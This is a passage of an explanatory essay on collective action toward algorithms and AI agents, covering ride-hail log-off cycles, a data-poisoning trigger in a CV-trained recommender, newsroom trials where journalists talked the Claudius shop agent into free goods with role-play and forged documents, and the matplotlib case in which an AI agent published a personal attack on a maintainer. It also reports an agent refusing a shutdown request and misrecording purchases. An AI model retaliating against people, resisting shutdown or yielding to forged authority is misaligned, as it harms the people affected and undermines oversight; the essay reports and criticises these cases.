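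| Riders | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The drivers lose more than half their benefit in both examples. Riders gain because those who get a trip pay less on average. In the model, riders who find no driver give up immediately, but Yu and colleagues note that in practice some would wait, which would reduce the riders' gain.

The pattern can persist even though it hurts the drivers, because no driver gains by abandoning it alone. A driver who logs in while the others are offline must cover the whole area, so pick-ups take a long time. A driver who logs off before the others waits longer for the next peak and then returns with everybody else.

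Yu and colleagues prove that, for many common patterns of demand, drivers as a group always lose from such cycles if the market is dense enough for quick pick-ups. The proof doesn't cover sparse markets, and it compares the cycles with a fare that is already the best possible for riders and drivers together. If a real platform keeps fares below that level, drivers might gain by forcing them up. The drivers at Reagan National also stayed offline for only a minute or two, perhaps too briefly for a large crowd to build up. They may have been right that going offline paid, but the model includes no data on their earnings.

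### How a platform can respond

The platform could respond by raising fares more slowly. A driver who makes $20 an hour earns about 33 cents a minute, so waiting offline can be worthwhile whenever the fare rises faster than that. Yu and colleagues consider a limit that low impractical because the platform couldn't react quickly to real shortages.

Platforms could also let drivers decline trips freely. A driver who stayed online while the others logged off could then accept only nearby riders, so staying online would be less of a burden. But drivers would also turn down unattractive trips at other times, which would make the service less reliable. Many platforms instead log drivers off if they decline several trips, which does little to deter drivers who are logging off anyway.

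Yu and colleagues recommend a minimum fare. In the first example, the 12 drivers can all find riders in six units of time only if demand averages two riders per unit, which is the demand at a fare of 0.6. With a minimum fare of 0.6, demand never exceeds two and is lower much of the time, so some drivers are left over after every cycle and the pattern can't keep repeating. Any minimum between 0.6 and 0.8 works and still lets the platform charge its intended fare of 0.8. As a rule of thumb, the minimum should be the fare at which demand would be double its usual level.

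More complicated schemes are still possible under a minimum fare, but they would probably require more communication. The minimum also protects drivers from very low fares, which is part of what they wanted from logging off.

### Group size and mistakes

Yu and colleagues assume that every driver follows the plan. Other researchers have studied how large a group must be to influence a system that learns from its members' data, and how much the members' mistakes matter. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) build on a result that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2023. In their example, a firm trains a program to suggest careers from people's CVs. Members of a group insert an unusual character into their CVs and label them "software developer". If the program learns the link, it will suggest that career for any CV containing the character.

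Let α be the group's share of the training data and q the share of everyone else's CVs that already contain the signal. Let d measure how strongly those CVs point to some other career, from 0 to 1. If the program fits its training data perfectly, then

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × q × d.

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders per member. A group that makes up 1% of the data has 99 outsiders per member. If one in 1,000 of the outsiders' CVs contains the signal and d is 1, the group is guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. If one in 100 contains it, the guarantee falls to 1%. A small group can therefore succeed if it picks a signal almost nobody else uses.

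*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) defines the critical mass as the smallest group that is sure to reach a chosen success rate. The critical mass for a 90% success rate in the first case is about 1% of the data. When several groups act at once, success also depends on whether their goals are compatible.

Karan and colleagues add a term for members who get the instructions wrong. Suppose 40% of the 1% group make mistakes. If they use an unrelated character, the guaranteed minimum success rate falls from 90% to about 84%, because fewer people send the right signal. If they use the right character but all attach the same wrong career, they teach the program the wrong link, and the minimum falls to about 17%. The actual success rate can be much higher.

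In an experiment with 20,000 training CVs, mistakes in both the text and the label reduced one group's success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group with 0.25% of the CVs and a 10% error rate did better than a group twice as large with a 40% error rate. The larger group had more correct CVs, about 60 compared with about 45, so its incorrect CVs must have reduced its success.

The formula doesn't apply directly to drivers, because the fare in the model depends on who is online now rather than on a program trained on drivers' past behaviour. A driver who forgets to log off only makes the shortage look slightly smaller.

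Mistakes are more serious for the DoorDash couriers. According to Yu and colleagues, the company raises the pay for an order each time a courier declines it, so a single acceptance ends the increase. Suppose it takes five refusals to reach $7. If 90% of couriers keep to the agreement, an order reaches that amount 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but if 70% do, it does so only 17% of the time. A courier who accepts early gets a job immediately, while the others earn nothing from the orders they decline.

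### The newsroom vending machine

Customers can also exploit an algorithm when the operator has invited them to try. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes over Slack. Many other people then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced, according to Anthropic, so they benefited from someone else's persuasion without any joint plan.

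According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), staff eventually lost interest in tricking the agent, Claudius, so the company asked the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to test it. Joanna Stern, a columnist there, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, with instructions to make a profit.

Claudius enforced its rules while only a handful of people were in the channel, but then nearly 70 journalists got access. One of them convinced it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for a day. Another cited an invented company rule and persuaded it to stop charging altogether. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine and gave them all away, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. By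 then the shop had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, the operators switched to a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Claudius began turning down requests for discounts again. Then the journalist who had made the Soviet argument produced false documents about who controlled the business. Both agents accepted them, and prices fell to zero a second time.

Each collapse can be traced to one or two people, and the whole newsroom benefited because the prices applied to everyone. Stern writes that colleagues worked with Claudius in small groups and "collectively tried to outsmart" it, so there was some joint effort. But the major successes she describes came from individual persuasion, so they are weak evidence of a coalition.

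A large group of customers can defeat an agent without coordinating. Suppose each customer independently has a 2% chance of persuading it to give its products away. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with five customers and 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%, with 70. One success can be enough, as when a single journalist persuaded the agent to make the snacks free for everyone. By contrast, one courier who breaks ranks can ruin the couriers' plan.

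The customers may also have collectively weakened the agent without meaning to. Anthropic and its project partner, the start-up Andon Labs, suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals because so many instructions and conversations had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

An agent can also mistake one person for a coalition. In Anthropic's office, an employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. The agent Claudius believed this without evidence and announced that a staff member had been elected to the job, and the project's overseers had to step in.

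### What the operators changed

Anthropic required the agent in its own offices to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also showed the agent what each item had cost and gave it a way to collect payment before ordering. The company considers the required checks among its most effective changes. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared, although staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

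The chief executive agent helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check against stories that could fool both.

By June 2026, a newer agent from Andon Labs was harder to trick. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to make it fail while it was buying supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter of official approval. It also refused a request to shut down and hand control to a human, which would be a serious fault if the person asking had the authority to do so.

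Dozens of simultaneous requests still overwhelmed the agent. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The task was different from running a shop, so the two newsroom trials aren't directly comparable. But the agent's resistance to one person's deception didn't help it handle requests from many people at once.

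### Would they do this to a human manager?

The drivers were exploiting a rule, and they could do the same with a human dispatcher who raised fares whenever cars ran short. If they also resent the algorithm, some might keep logging off even after the platform introduced a minimum fare. The model predicts that the log-offs would stop, but it assumes that drivers care only about money and time. Yu and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson that describes drivers gaming the system to "regain their autonomy". That suggests some drivers object to being managed by an algorithm, though they might feel the same about a human who managed them as closely.

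A human dispatcher might be harder to fool, since a dispatcher who sees a whole car park of drivers go offline in the same minute will suspect a trick. The automated system reacts to the number of drivers online and not to why the others left, so automation could encourage this kind of coalition even if no one involved dislikes machines.

The journalists had even less reason for hostility. Anthropic wanted them to find weaknesses and praised them afterwards, and they said goodbye to Claudius when the trial ended. Anthropic staff, who had repeatedly tricked the agent, also protected it from its own mistakes. When it was about to agree to an illegal contract for onions, an employee warned it about the law. Another told it that the wage it was offering for a security guard was below California's minimum.

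Still, the journalists might have treated a human shopkeeper differently. In the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, American participants felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than a human. Forging documents to deceive a colleague would also normally risk punishment, and a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to read 140 messages about being a Soviet vending machine.

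## When the machine label costs little or nothing

People do not always treat a known machine worse than a human. Godazgar and colleagues, who found an 18% penalty in the 12-point game, mention other experiments in which the penalty shrank or vanished when the machine played fairly, when players couldn't tell who had contributed what, or when people shared a norm of cooperating.

### A machine that is fair but no pushover

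Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested how much a machine's conduct matters. They had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. If both players cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other got 10. Before choosing, the players sent each other two messages, but they could break any promise they made. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". The other half knew only that a partner could be either.

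The machines all ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short description of their character. Selfish agents were described as caring only about their own points, cooperative agents as trying to maximise their partner's points as well as their own, and fair agents as caring about fairness and both players' points, with some priority for their own. None had instructions about when to cooperate or whether to keep promises.

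The supplement to *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, gives these results for the students who knew what their partners were.

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Partner's broken promises | Participant's broken promises | Participant's cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
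| Fair agent | 87.5% | 9.6% | 56.8% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 0% | 68.2% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 71.7% | 79.2% | 26.5 points lower |

The 3.8-point gap between fair agents and humans could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). But its 95% interval extends to 13.1 points, about the size of the gap Karpus and colleagues found in their prisoner's dilemma, so a sizeable penalty remains possible.

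The cooperative agents kept every promise, and participants rated them as far more trustworthy than other humans. Yet participants broke about two-thirds of their own promises to these agents. A participant who defected against a cooperative agent earned 10 extra points, and the agent earned 60 fewer. Many second players in the Trust game had also exploited a machine that cooperated first.

The fair agents broke roughly one promise in ten, so a participant would have seen about one broken promise over the ten rounds. Experts who read the agents' reasoning judged that the fair agents defected mainly to avoid being cheated or ending up with an unequal result. The selfish agents defected mostly because it earned them more.

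Participants still broke promises to the fair agents more often than to humans, but the share of rounds with a kept agreement was similar because the fair agents secured more agreements. With humans, participants reached an agreement in 75.5% of rounds and kept it 54.8% of the time, so about 41% of rounds had a kept agreement. With fair agents, they reached an agreement in 87.5% of rounds and kept it 43.2% of the time, which gives about 38%.

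Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents succeeded because they behaved like people, who tend to cooperate but stop when others don't. The cooperative agents never broke a promise, yet they got much less cooperation. This doesn't show that breaking promises helped, because the fair agents differed from the cooperative ones in their messages as well as their choices, and the researchers never tested a fair agent that kept every promise.

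Among students who knew what their partners were, those who met the fair agents were all in Xi'an, while those who met humans or the other agents were all in Kunming. Some of the fair agents' advantage could therefore come from differences between the students in the two cities.

The sessions without labels help a little, because the students who met humans and those who met fair agents were all in Xi'an. Their cooperation rates differed by only 2.2 points, even though students could generally tell when they were dealing with a machine. But fair agents led cooperative agents, who played students in Taiyuan, by just 4.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.70). The evidence that fair agents can match humans is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do better than purely cooperative ones.

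### When nobody can single out the machine

In a public goods game, the machine label made no measurable difference, whether the programmed player contributed everything or nothing. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 participants in groups of three humans and one programmed player, and told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

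In each of ten rounds, every player had 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. The program followed one of three strategies: contributing all its tokens, matching the group's average from the previous round, or contributing nothing. Participants didn't know its strategy. After each round, they saw the group's total but not who had given what.

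Contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. The average differed by 0.4 tokens between groups with a supposed human and groups with a supposed AI. The 90% interval runs from 3.75 tokens lower with an AI to 2.95 higher, which is within the 5 tokens that the researchers treated as negligible. The researchers did not register this test in advance. The test also treats members of the same group as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

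The program's strategy also made little difference, partly because participants saw only the group's total contribution. Suppose a participant gives 40 tokens and sees a total of 160. The other three gave 120 between them, but the AI may have given nothing while the other two humans gave 60 each, or it may have given 100 while they gave 10 each. Mutzner and colleagues argue that people who can't tell who gave what respond to the group as a whole, so they can't act on the label.

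Participants also could not make only the AI lose tokens. Every token in the fund paid each of the four players 1.5/4 = 0.375 tokens, so someone who held back 40 tokens to spite the AI would cost it and each of the other two humans 15 tokens.

This may matter more than hiding who gave what. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, ran a similar game with nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. These participants contributed an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens a round than those who believed their partners were human, although they too saw only the total. The gap was similar, at 1.5 to 5.8 tokens, when participants saw what each player had given.

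When participants believed that only one or two of their partners were machines, they contributed as much as in groups they believed were all human. In the mixed groups, contributing less would also have hurt at least one other person. This comparison was only exploratory, but the result fits the idea that participants kept up their contributions out of concern for the other humans.

The penalty also disappeared when players could both reward and punish each other, but not when they could do only one. When they could only reward, people who got two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could get away with. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this, even though players used it in only about 4% of cases. The researchers had not predicted this effect and regard their explanation as exploratory.

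### What people think others expect

People may treat a machine worse partly because they expect nobody to mind. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, using an experiment with four roles. A Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary, who has none. If the Helper doesn't share, a Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the Helper's. A Trustor then learns what either the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The researchers triple the amount, and the recipient chooses how much to return. A bot can fill any role except the Trustor's.

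When the Beneficiary was human, 86% of Helpers shared, compared with 59% when it was a bot. Among Punishers, 48% punished a Helper who refused to share with a human, and 27% punished one who refused to share with a bot.

Trustors were also more lenient towards people who gave a bot nothing. They sent 14% of their money to Helpers who had refused to share with a human and 27% to those who had refused to share with a bot. Helpers who shared got about the same whether the recipient was a human (68%) or a bot (63%). Sharing with a human therefore increased trust by 54 percentage points, and sharing with a bot by 36. Punishing someone for refusing to share with a human increased trust in the Punisher by 21 points, compared with only 5 when the refused recipient was a bot.

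People did not excuse bots in the same way. When a bot refused to share with a human, 42% of Punishers punished it, close to the 48% who punished a human for doing so. Participants expected bots to share but were less willing to punish refusals to share with bots. In a bargaining group, two people who left out a machine might expect little disapproval from others, though this experiment didn't test coalitions.

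The researchers then asked other participants to estimate what percentage of people believed that Helpers should share. Sharing raised trust more among participants who gave higher estimates, by about 2.6 points for every 10 percentage points in the estimate. These participants made hypothetical decisions, and the correlation doesn't show that beliefs about the norm caused the extra trust.

Two further experiments tested the cause by telling Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. In one, the message said that 93% of participants in an earlier study thought so. It raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with humans from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect for humans who shared with bots. In the other, the message mentioned only a majority. It raised the trust that humans gained by sharing with bots from 37 to 46 points, but had no clear effect for bots that shared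 with humans.

These mixed results are weak evidence that a message about norms can reduce the penalty. The 93% figure was true only for sharing between humans, and only 52% of participants believed it when the message was about humans sharing with bots. The main analyses excluded people who didn't believe the message. When the researchers included them, the effect in the second experiment was no longer statistically significant. Both experiments measured only trust in Helpers, so they don't show whether the message would make people share more with bots or punish those who refuse.

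### Why majority bargaining may be different

The machine label mattered most where people could make machines bear a loss without hurting another human. The fair agents in Wang and colleagues' study are the exception.

| Setting | Could people make only machines bear the loss? | Did the label cost the machine anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Godazgar and colleagues: 12-point game | Yes | Yes, about 18% of earnings |
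| Makovi and colleagues: sharing with a bot | Yes | Yes, 59% shared instead of 86% |
| Makovi and colleagues: shared fund, three supposed machines | Yes | Yes, people contributed less |
| Makovi and colleagues: shared fund, one or two supposed machines | No | No clear cost |
| Mutzner and colleagues: shared fund, one supposed AI | No | No clear cost |
| Wang and colleagues: fair agent in a prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No clear cost |

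Having other humans in the group protects a machine in one game and exposes it in another, perhaps because the losses fall on different players. In a shared fund, anyone who holds back hurts the other humans as well as the machine. In the 12-point game, players see every offer and choose whom to leave out, so they can exclude the machine and partner with another human. This fits the larger penalty in groups with a human majority.

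Fair conduct may also be less effective in bargaining. Playing like humans did little to help the players labelled AI, but those players couldn't send messages, whereas the fair agents used messages to secure agreements. The fair agents also had no rivals, because each participant had only one possible partner in a round.

Norms could also help explain the difference. Mutzner and colleagues found that people considered it very unacceptable to contribute nothing to the shared fund. Two players who split 12 points between themselves less clearly break a norm, since the rules allow any pair to do so.

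Nationality is a simpler explanation that none of these studies rules out. Godazgar and colleagues recruited in the United States, as did Makovi and colleagues for the experiments on sharing with bots. Wang and colleagues recruited in China. The largest group in the study by Mutzner and colleagues was South African (36%), and only 15% of participants were from the United States. The penalty in the Trust game varied by country, so differences in nationality could explain some of the contrast.

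Mutzner and colleagues propose comparing groups that see only the total with groups that see each member's contribution. Makovi and colleagues made that comparison, but only in groups where all three partners had the same label, so participants had no human to favour over a machine. A better test would recruit all participants from one country, group three humans with one programmed player, and run three versions of the game. Players would see only the total in the first version and each contribution in the second. In the third, they could also vote to deny one member a share of the fund. In each version, the programmed player would be labelled human in some groups and AI in others. If the penalty appeared in the second version, seeing the machine's contributions would be enough to produce it. If it appeared only in the third, the power to exclude would be the more likely cause.

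Requiring all three players to agree to a deal in the 12-point game could show how much of the AI's loss comes from the threat of exclusion. Everyone would still see the labels and offers, but nobody could leave the AI out. If players labelled AI still received less, the threat of exclusion couldn't be the reason, and it might be that people think a machine deserves a smaller share.

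## How an AI agent should respond to being left out

When people shut an AI agent out, it can accept the decision, ask for reasons, offer better terms, exclude them in return, side with other machines, pose as a human or attack whoever excluded it. Its choice affects both what it gets and how much people trust it afterwards. An agent that represents someone also has a duty to that principal, who bears the loss. No experiment has compared all these responses, but one agent's choice in February 2026 is unusually well documented.

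### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make it faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. In its log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent reported that the change cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

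Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required a human who understood the code to be involved in every change. They had also reserved this task for beginners. In his four-part blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and that writing it up for a newcomer took him longer than making the change would have.

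The maintainers were a coalition in the broad sense, since they had agreed on a rule that bound outsiders. They had also agreed openly, which players in most of the bargaining experiments couldn't do. But they wanted to save volunteers' time and train new programmers, not to profit at a machine's expense.

Rathbun searched Shambaugh's record, found that he had contributed similar improvements, including a speed-up of 25%, and called the refusal hypocritical. It then published an attack of about 1,100 words that named him, and linked to it from the closed proposal. In his first post, which Longterm Wiki has archived, Shambaugh says the agent speculated about his insecurity, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In its log, the agent headed one section "Counterattack" and listed an appeal to the other maintainers only as a next step to consider if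 the "gatekeeping" continued.

The attack gained the agent nothing. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between computers, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone. But about a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had followed a link straight to its post. Rathbun published an apology, left the attack online and went on submitting code to other projects.

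An anonymous person later came forward as the operator. In an account reproduced on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator switched between models from several companies and gave the agent little guidance. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said they reacted to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". They kept the agent running for six more days without explaining why.

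The agent also had a personality file that it could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be obnoxious. The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it.

Nobody has verified this version of events. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity record, published in an earlier post on The Shamblog, which shows 59 hours of continuous activity with the attack 8 hours in. One person could not have done all that by hand, but the attack itself took only an hour or two. Shambaugh acknowledged in an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines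 of the AI Revolution* that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post that borrowed Shambaugh's title, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that an owner could also easily prompt one to do it.

### Accepting, asking and appealing

In his public reply to the agent, Shambaugh wrote that anyone who disagreed with a decision should start with "a comment asking for explanation or clarification". This is a better way to object because it takes one message, and the answer can show whether the agent has run into a mistake, a rule or somebody's personal preference. Its principal needs to know which, because a mistake is worth correcting, but a rule may not be worth fighting. In this case, the agent could have learned the reason before doing any work by reading the comments on the task.

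Shambaugh also asked AI agents not to lobby the maintainers about their AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating among themselves. This request seems reasonable, because an agent can write objections with almost no effort, while each one takes up a volunteer's time. The agent can instead report the refusal to its principal, who can decide whether the rule is worth challenging. The number of appeals then depends on how many people care enough to make one.

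The operator would have lost very little by accepting the refusal and moving on, since plenty of other scientific software has bugs to fix. Acceptance is also the response least likely to damage trust. An agent acting on someone's behalf should still tell them what happened, so that they can object.

In fast bargaining such as the 12-point game, an agent that is left out may have to respond without anyone to appeal to, and it has little basis for judging why it was excluded. If ten rounds all ended in two-player deals, luck alone would leave it out of at least six about 8% of the time. The bias that Godazgar and colleagues measured would leave it out of four or five, instead of the three or four expected by chance. An agent couldn't detect a difference that small from its own experience, so it would often be wrong to accuse its partners of bias.

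### Offering better terms

When two people have agreed to take 6 points each, the agent can offer one of them 7 and keep 5 for its principal. Even if people accept only half the time, the principal gets 2.5 points on average instead of nothing. A human in the same position would do the same, so the offer shouldn't harm trust as long as the agent keeps to it.

The concession risks becoming permanent. An agent that opens every round by offering 7 of the 12 points keeps 5 instead of 6, a loss of 17%, even with people who would have split evenly. The other players also learn to expect a larger share from machines. The agent can limit this by opening with an equal split, conceding only after a refusal, and stopping at a minimum share set by its principal.

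An agent can offer better terms without leaving its principal worse off if the deal creates value. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. In each of three games, players could bargain on their own or use an assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistant recommended moves in one game, commented on the player's own plans in another, and in the third bargained for the player, who couldn't overrule it.

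All-human groups in an earlier study achieved 53.7% of the possible gains from trade. Groups with access to the delegate achieved an estimated 8.4 percentage points more, while the other two kinds of assistance added 0.6 and 2.6 points. The evidence for the delegate is suggestive at best, because the result is not statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of assistance (p = 0.10).

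The delegates don't appear to have profited at other people's expense. In games where a delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer averaged 21.8% of the possible gains, compared with 17.9% for players in the all-human groups. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and good bargainers may have been more likely to make their own offers.

In a market like this, an agent facing exclusion could truthfully argue that the others would miss good trades by leaving it out. The experiment doesn't show whether people would listen. Zhu and colleagues hid who was using AI so that players would judge offers on their merits. Nobody could refuse a delegate for being a machine, so the study contains no evidence of a coalition or a machine penalty. In the 12-point game, an agent couldn't truthfully make this argument, because the total is fixed.

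### Answering in kind

If the same players meet repeatedly, an agent can exclude those who excluded it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied such strategies in two main tournaments, for which he invited people to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma (*The Evolution of Cooperation*, 1984). Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both.

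Two players who both follow tit for tat can't recover from a mistake. Suppose they have been cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other copies the defection, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round until the game ends. In the prisoner's dilemma that the fair GPT-4 agents played, two cooperators get 70 points each, while a lone defector gets 80 and leaves the partner with 10. Alternating this way would give each player an average of 45 points a round instead of 70.

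A misunderstanding can start the same cycle. If an agent mistakes a routine refusal for an attack and retaliates, the other person sees an unprovoked attack. Rathbun responded to a rule about who may do beginners' tasks as if it were an act of prejudice.

Players can end the echo by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If each forgives with probability g, the echo ends at the first chance to forgive with probability g, at the second with probability (1 − g)g, and so on. The average number of chances it takes is

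1 × g + 2 × (1 − g)g + 3 × (1 − g)²g + … = 1/g.

Every chance except the last leads to another retaliation. Each retaliation loses the pair 50 points, since they get 80 + 10 = 90 in total instead of 140. The last column of the table shows the downside of forgiving too easily. A player who always defects gets 80 when the other forgives and 40 when both defect, an average of 40 + 40g.

| Probability of forgiving | Average chances needed | Average retaliations | Points the pair loses to retaliation | Constant defector's earnings per round |
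|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | Endless | 50 every round | 40 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 9 | 450 | 44 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 100 | 53 |
| 3/4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 17 | 70 |

If an agent forgives more than three-quarters of defections, the other player earns more by always defecting than the 70 points from cooperating. Forgiving one defection in three ends a cycle of alternating retaliation fairly quickly and still makes constant defection unprofitable. If the other player never forgives, the agent has a chance to end the cycle only every second round, so the dispute lasts about twice as long as it would if both forgave.

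Axelrod's tournaments also showed the risk of forgiving too much. He calculated that a program that waited for two defections in a row before retaliating would have won the first tournament. Somebody entered it in the second, and it finished 24th because other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate.

The size of a response matters as well as its frequency. Axelrod suggested that it might be better to return only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat. If both sides did so, the tenth response would be about 35% as large as the original offence (0.9¹⁰). If each side responded 10% more strongly, the tenth response would be 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰). Rathbun escalated by far more than 10% when it publicly attacked someone's character over the refusal of a change that would have saved seven microseconds.

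In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), a book about the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse an escalated dispute. One side announces a small concession, carries it out unconditionally as promised, and invites the other side to respond. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. The first side keeps its ability to defend itself throughout.

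Shambaugh's reply to Rathbun resembled Osgood's first step. He told the agent that its personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but he would hold off. "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same," he wrote. The agent later apologised, though his restraint may not have been the reason, since the operator had told it to act more professionally.

An agent left out within a group can often reciprocate without showing hostility. If one person in the 12-point game shuts it out, it can make its next offer to the other person, then go back to treating both alike. Its principal loses nothing, and the first person has a reason to include the agent next time. But the agent should respond this way only to whoever excluded it, because punishing people in general gives bystanders a reason to join a coalition against it.

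### Siding with other machines

In a group with one human and two AI agents, the agents can take six points each and leave the human with nothing. Both are doing their job if each accepts because it has no better offer. But if they prefer each other because they are machines, they are treating the human the way people treated players labelled AI. They would also be doing what one student in the guessing game suspected, which was that language models would cooperate with each other.

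Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether language-model agents favour their own group. They split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between two recipients. Each agent chose from 13 options, and giving more to one recipient always meant giving less to the other. When everyone was an agent, the agents favoured recipients from their own group under all three payoff schemes. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared and they chose options near the middle.

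The agents treated other agents unequally but showed no detectable preference for machines over humans. This is mildly reassuring, although they could still have a bias too small to detect. They were dividing points between others, and nobody had excluded them beforehand, so agents that were serving a principal or had been repeatedly excluded might choose differently. The experiment also did not let agents form coalitions.

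A human left out of a deal between two agents can lose trust in them even if the deal was innocent, because the human can't tell whether they agreed on it in advance. Suspicion of collusion is harder to dismiss if both agents run on the same model. An agent can reduce that suspicion by making the human an equally good offer first, and by keeping a record that shows its principal why it chose its partner.

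### Passing as human

An agent that passed as human might avoid the machine penalty, as Cicero may have done at Diplomacy. But people who discover the deception have reason to doubt the agent's other statements and to be suspicious of every anonymous partner. The deception also denies people the choice of whether to deal with a machine. The law may require disclosure in some settings, and developers have set their own standards.

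Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude models should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone they deal with, even with white lies. A business can give Claude a persona with a different name, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, but should not exploit their psychological weaknesses. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

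OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. On any ordinary reading, a model that told other bargainers it was a person would violate this. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which rules out most manipulation. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which would seem to include a software project's rules on contributions.

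Both companies would therefore rule out a false claim to be human, and neither would accept Rathbun's attack. Their guidance is less helpful on how hard an agent should push when people exclude it unfairly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the spec's new examples because several considerations already settle their answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

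These documents also describe what the companies want from their models, but an agent's owner may want something else. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their websites, but Rathbun, whose operator used models from several providers, published one. Rathbun never hid that it was a machine, but that honesty did not stop it from publishing the attack.

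### When yielding costs the principal

If agents withdraw whenever people exclude them, people stay in control of where machines take part. This matters because agents are easy to multiply. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. Even polite agents could overwhelm a group of volunteers if each agent contested every refusal. People can keep an activity for themselves only if most agents accept being excluded.

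When the agent is a delegate, however, its restraint reduces its principal's earnings. Players labelled as delegates in the 12-point game earned about 17% less than those labelled human, although they had no reason to hold back, and a delegate that never made a counteroffer would presumably have earned even less. In the chip-trading game, access to the delegate raised each player's gains by an estimated 2.8 percentage points from a base of 17.9, or about 16%. That estimate is uncertain and the two games are very different, but a 17% penalty would cancel such a gain.

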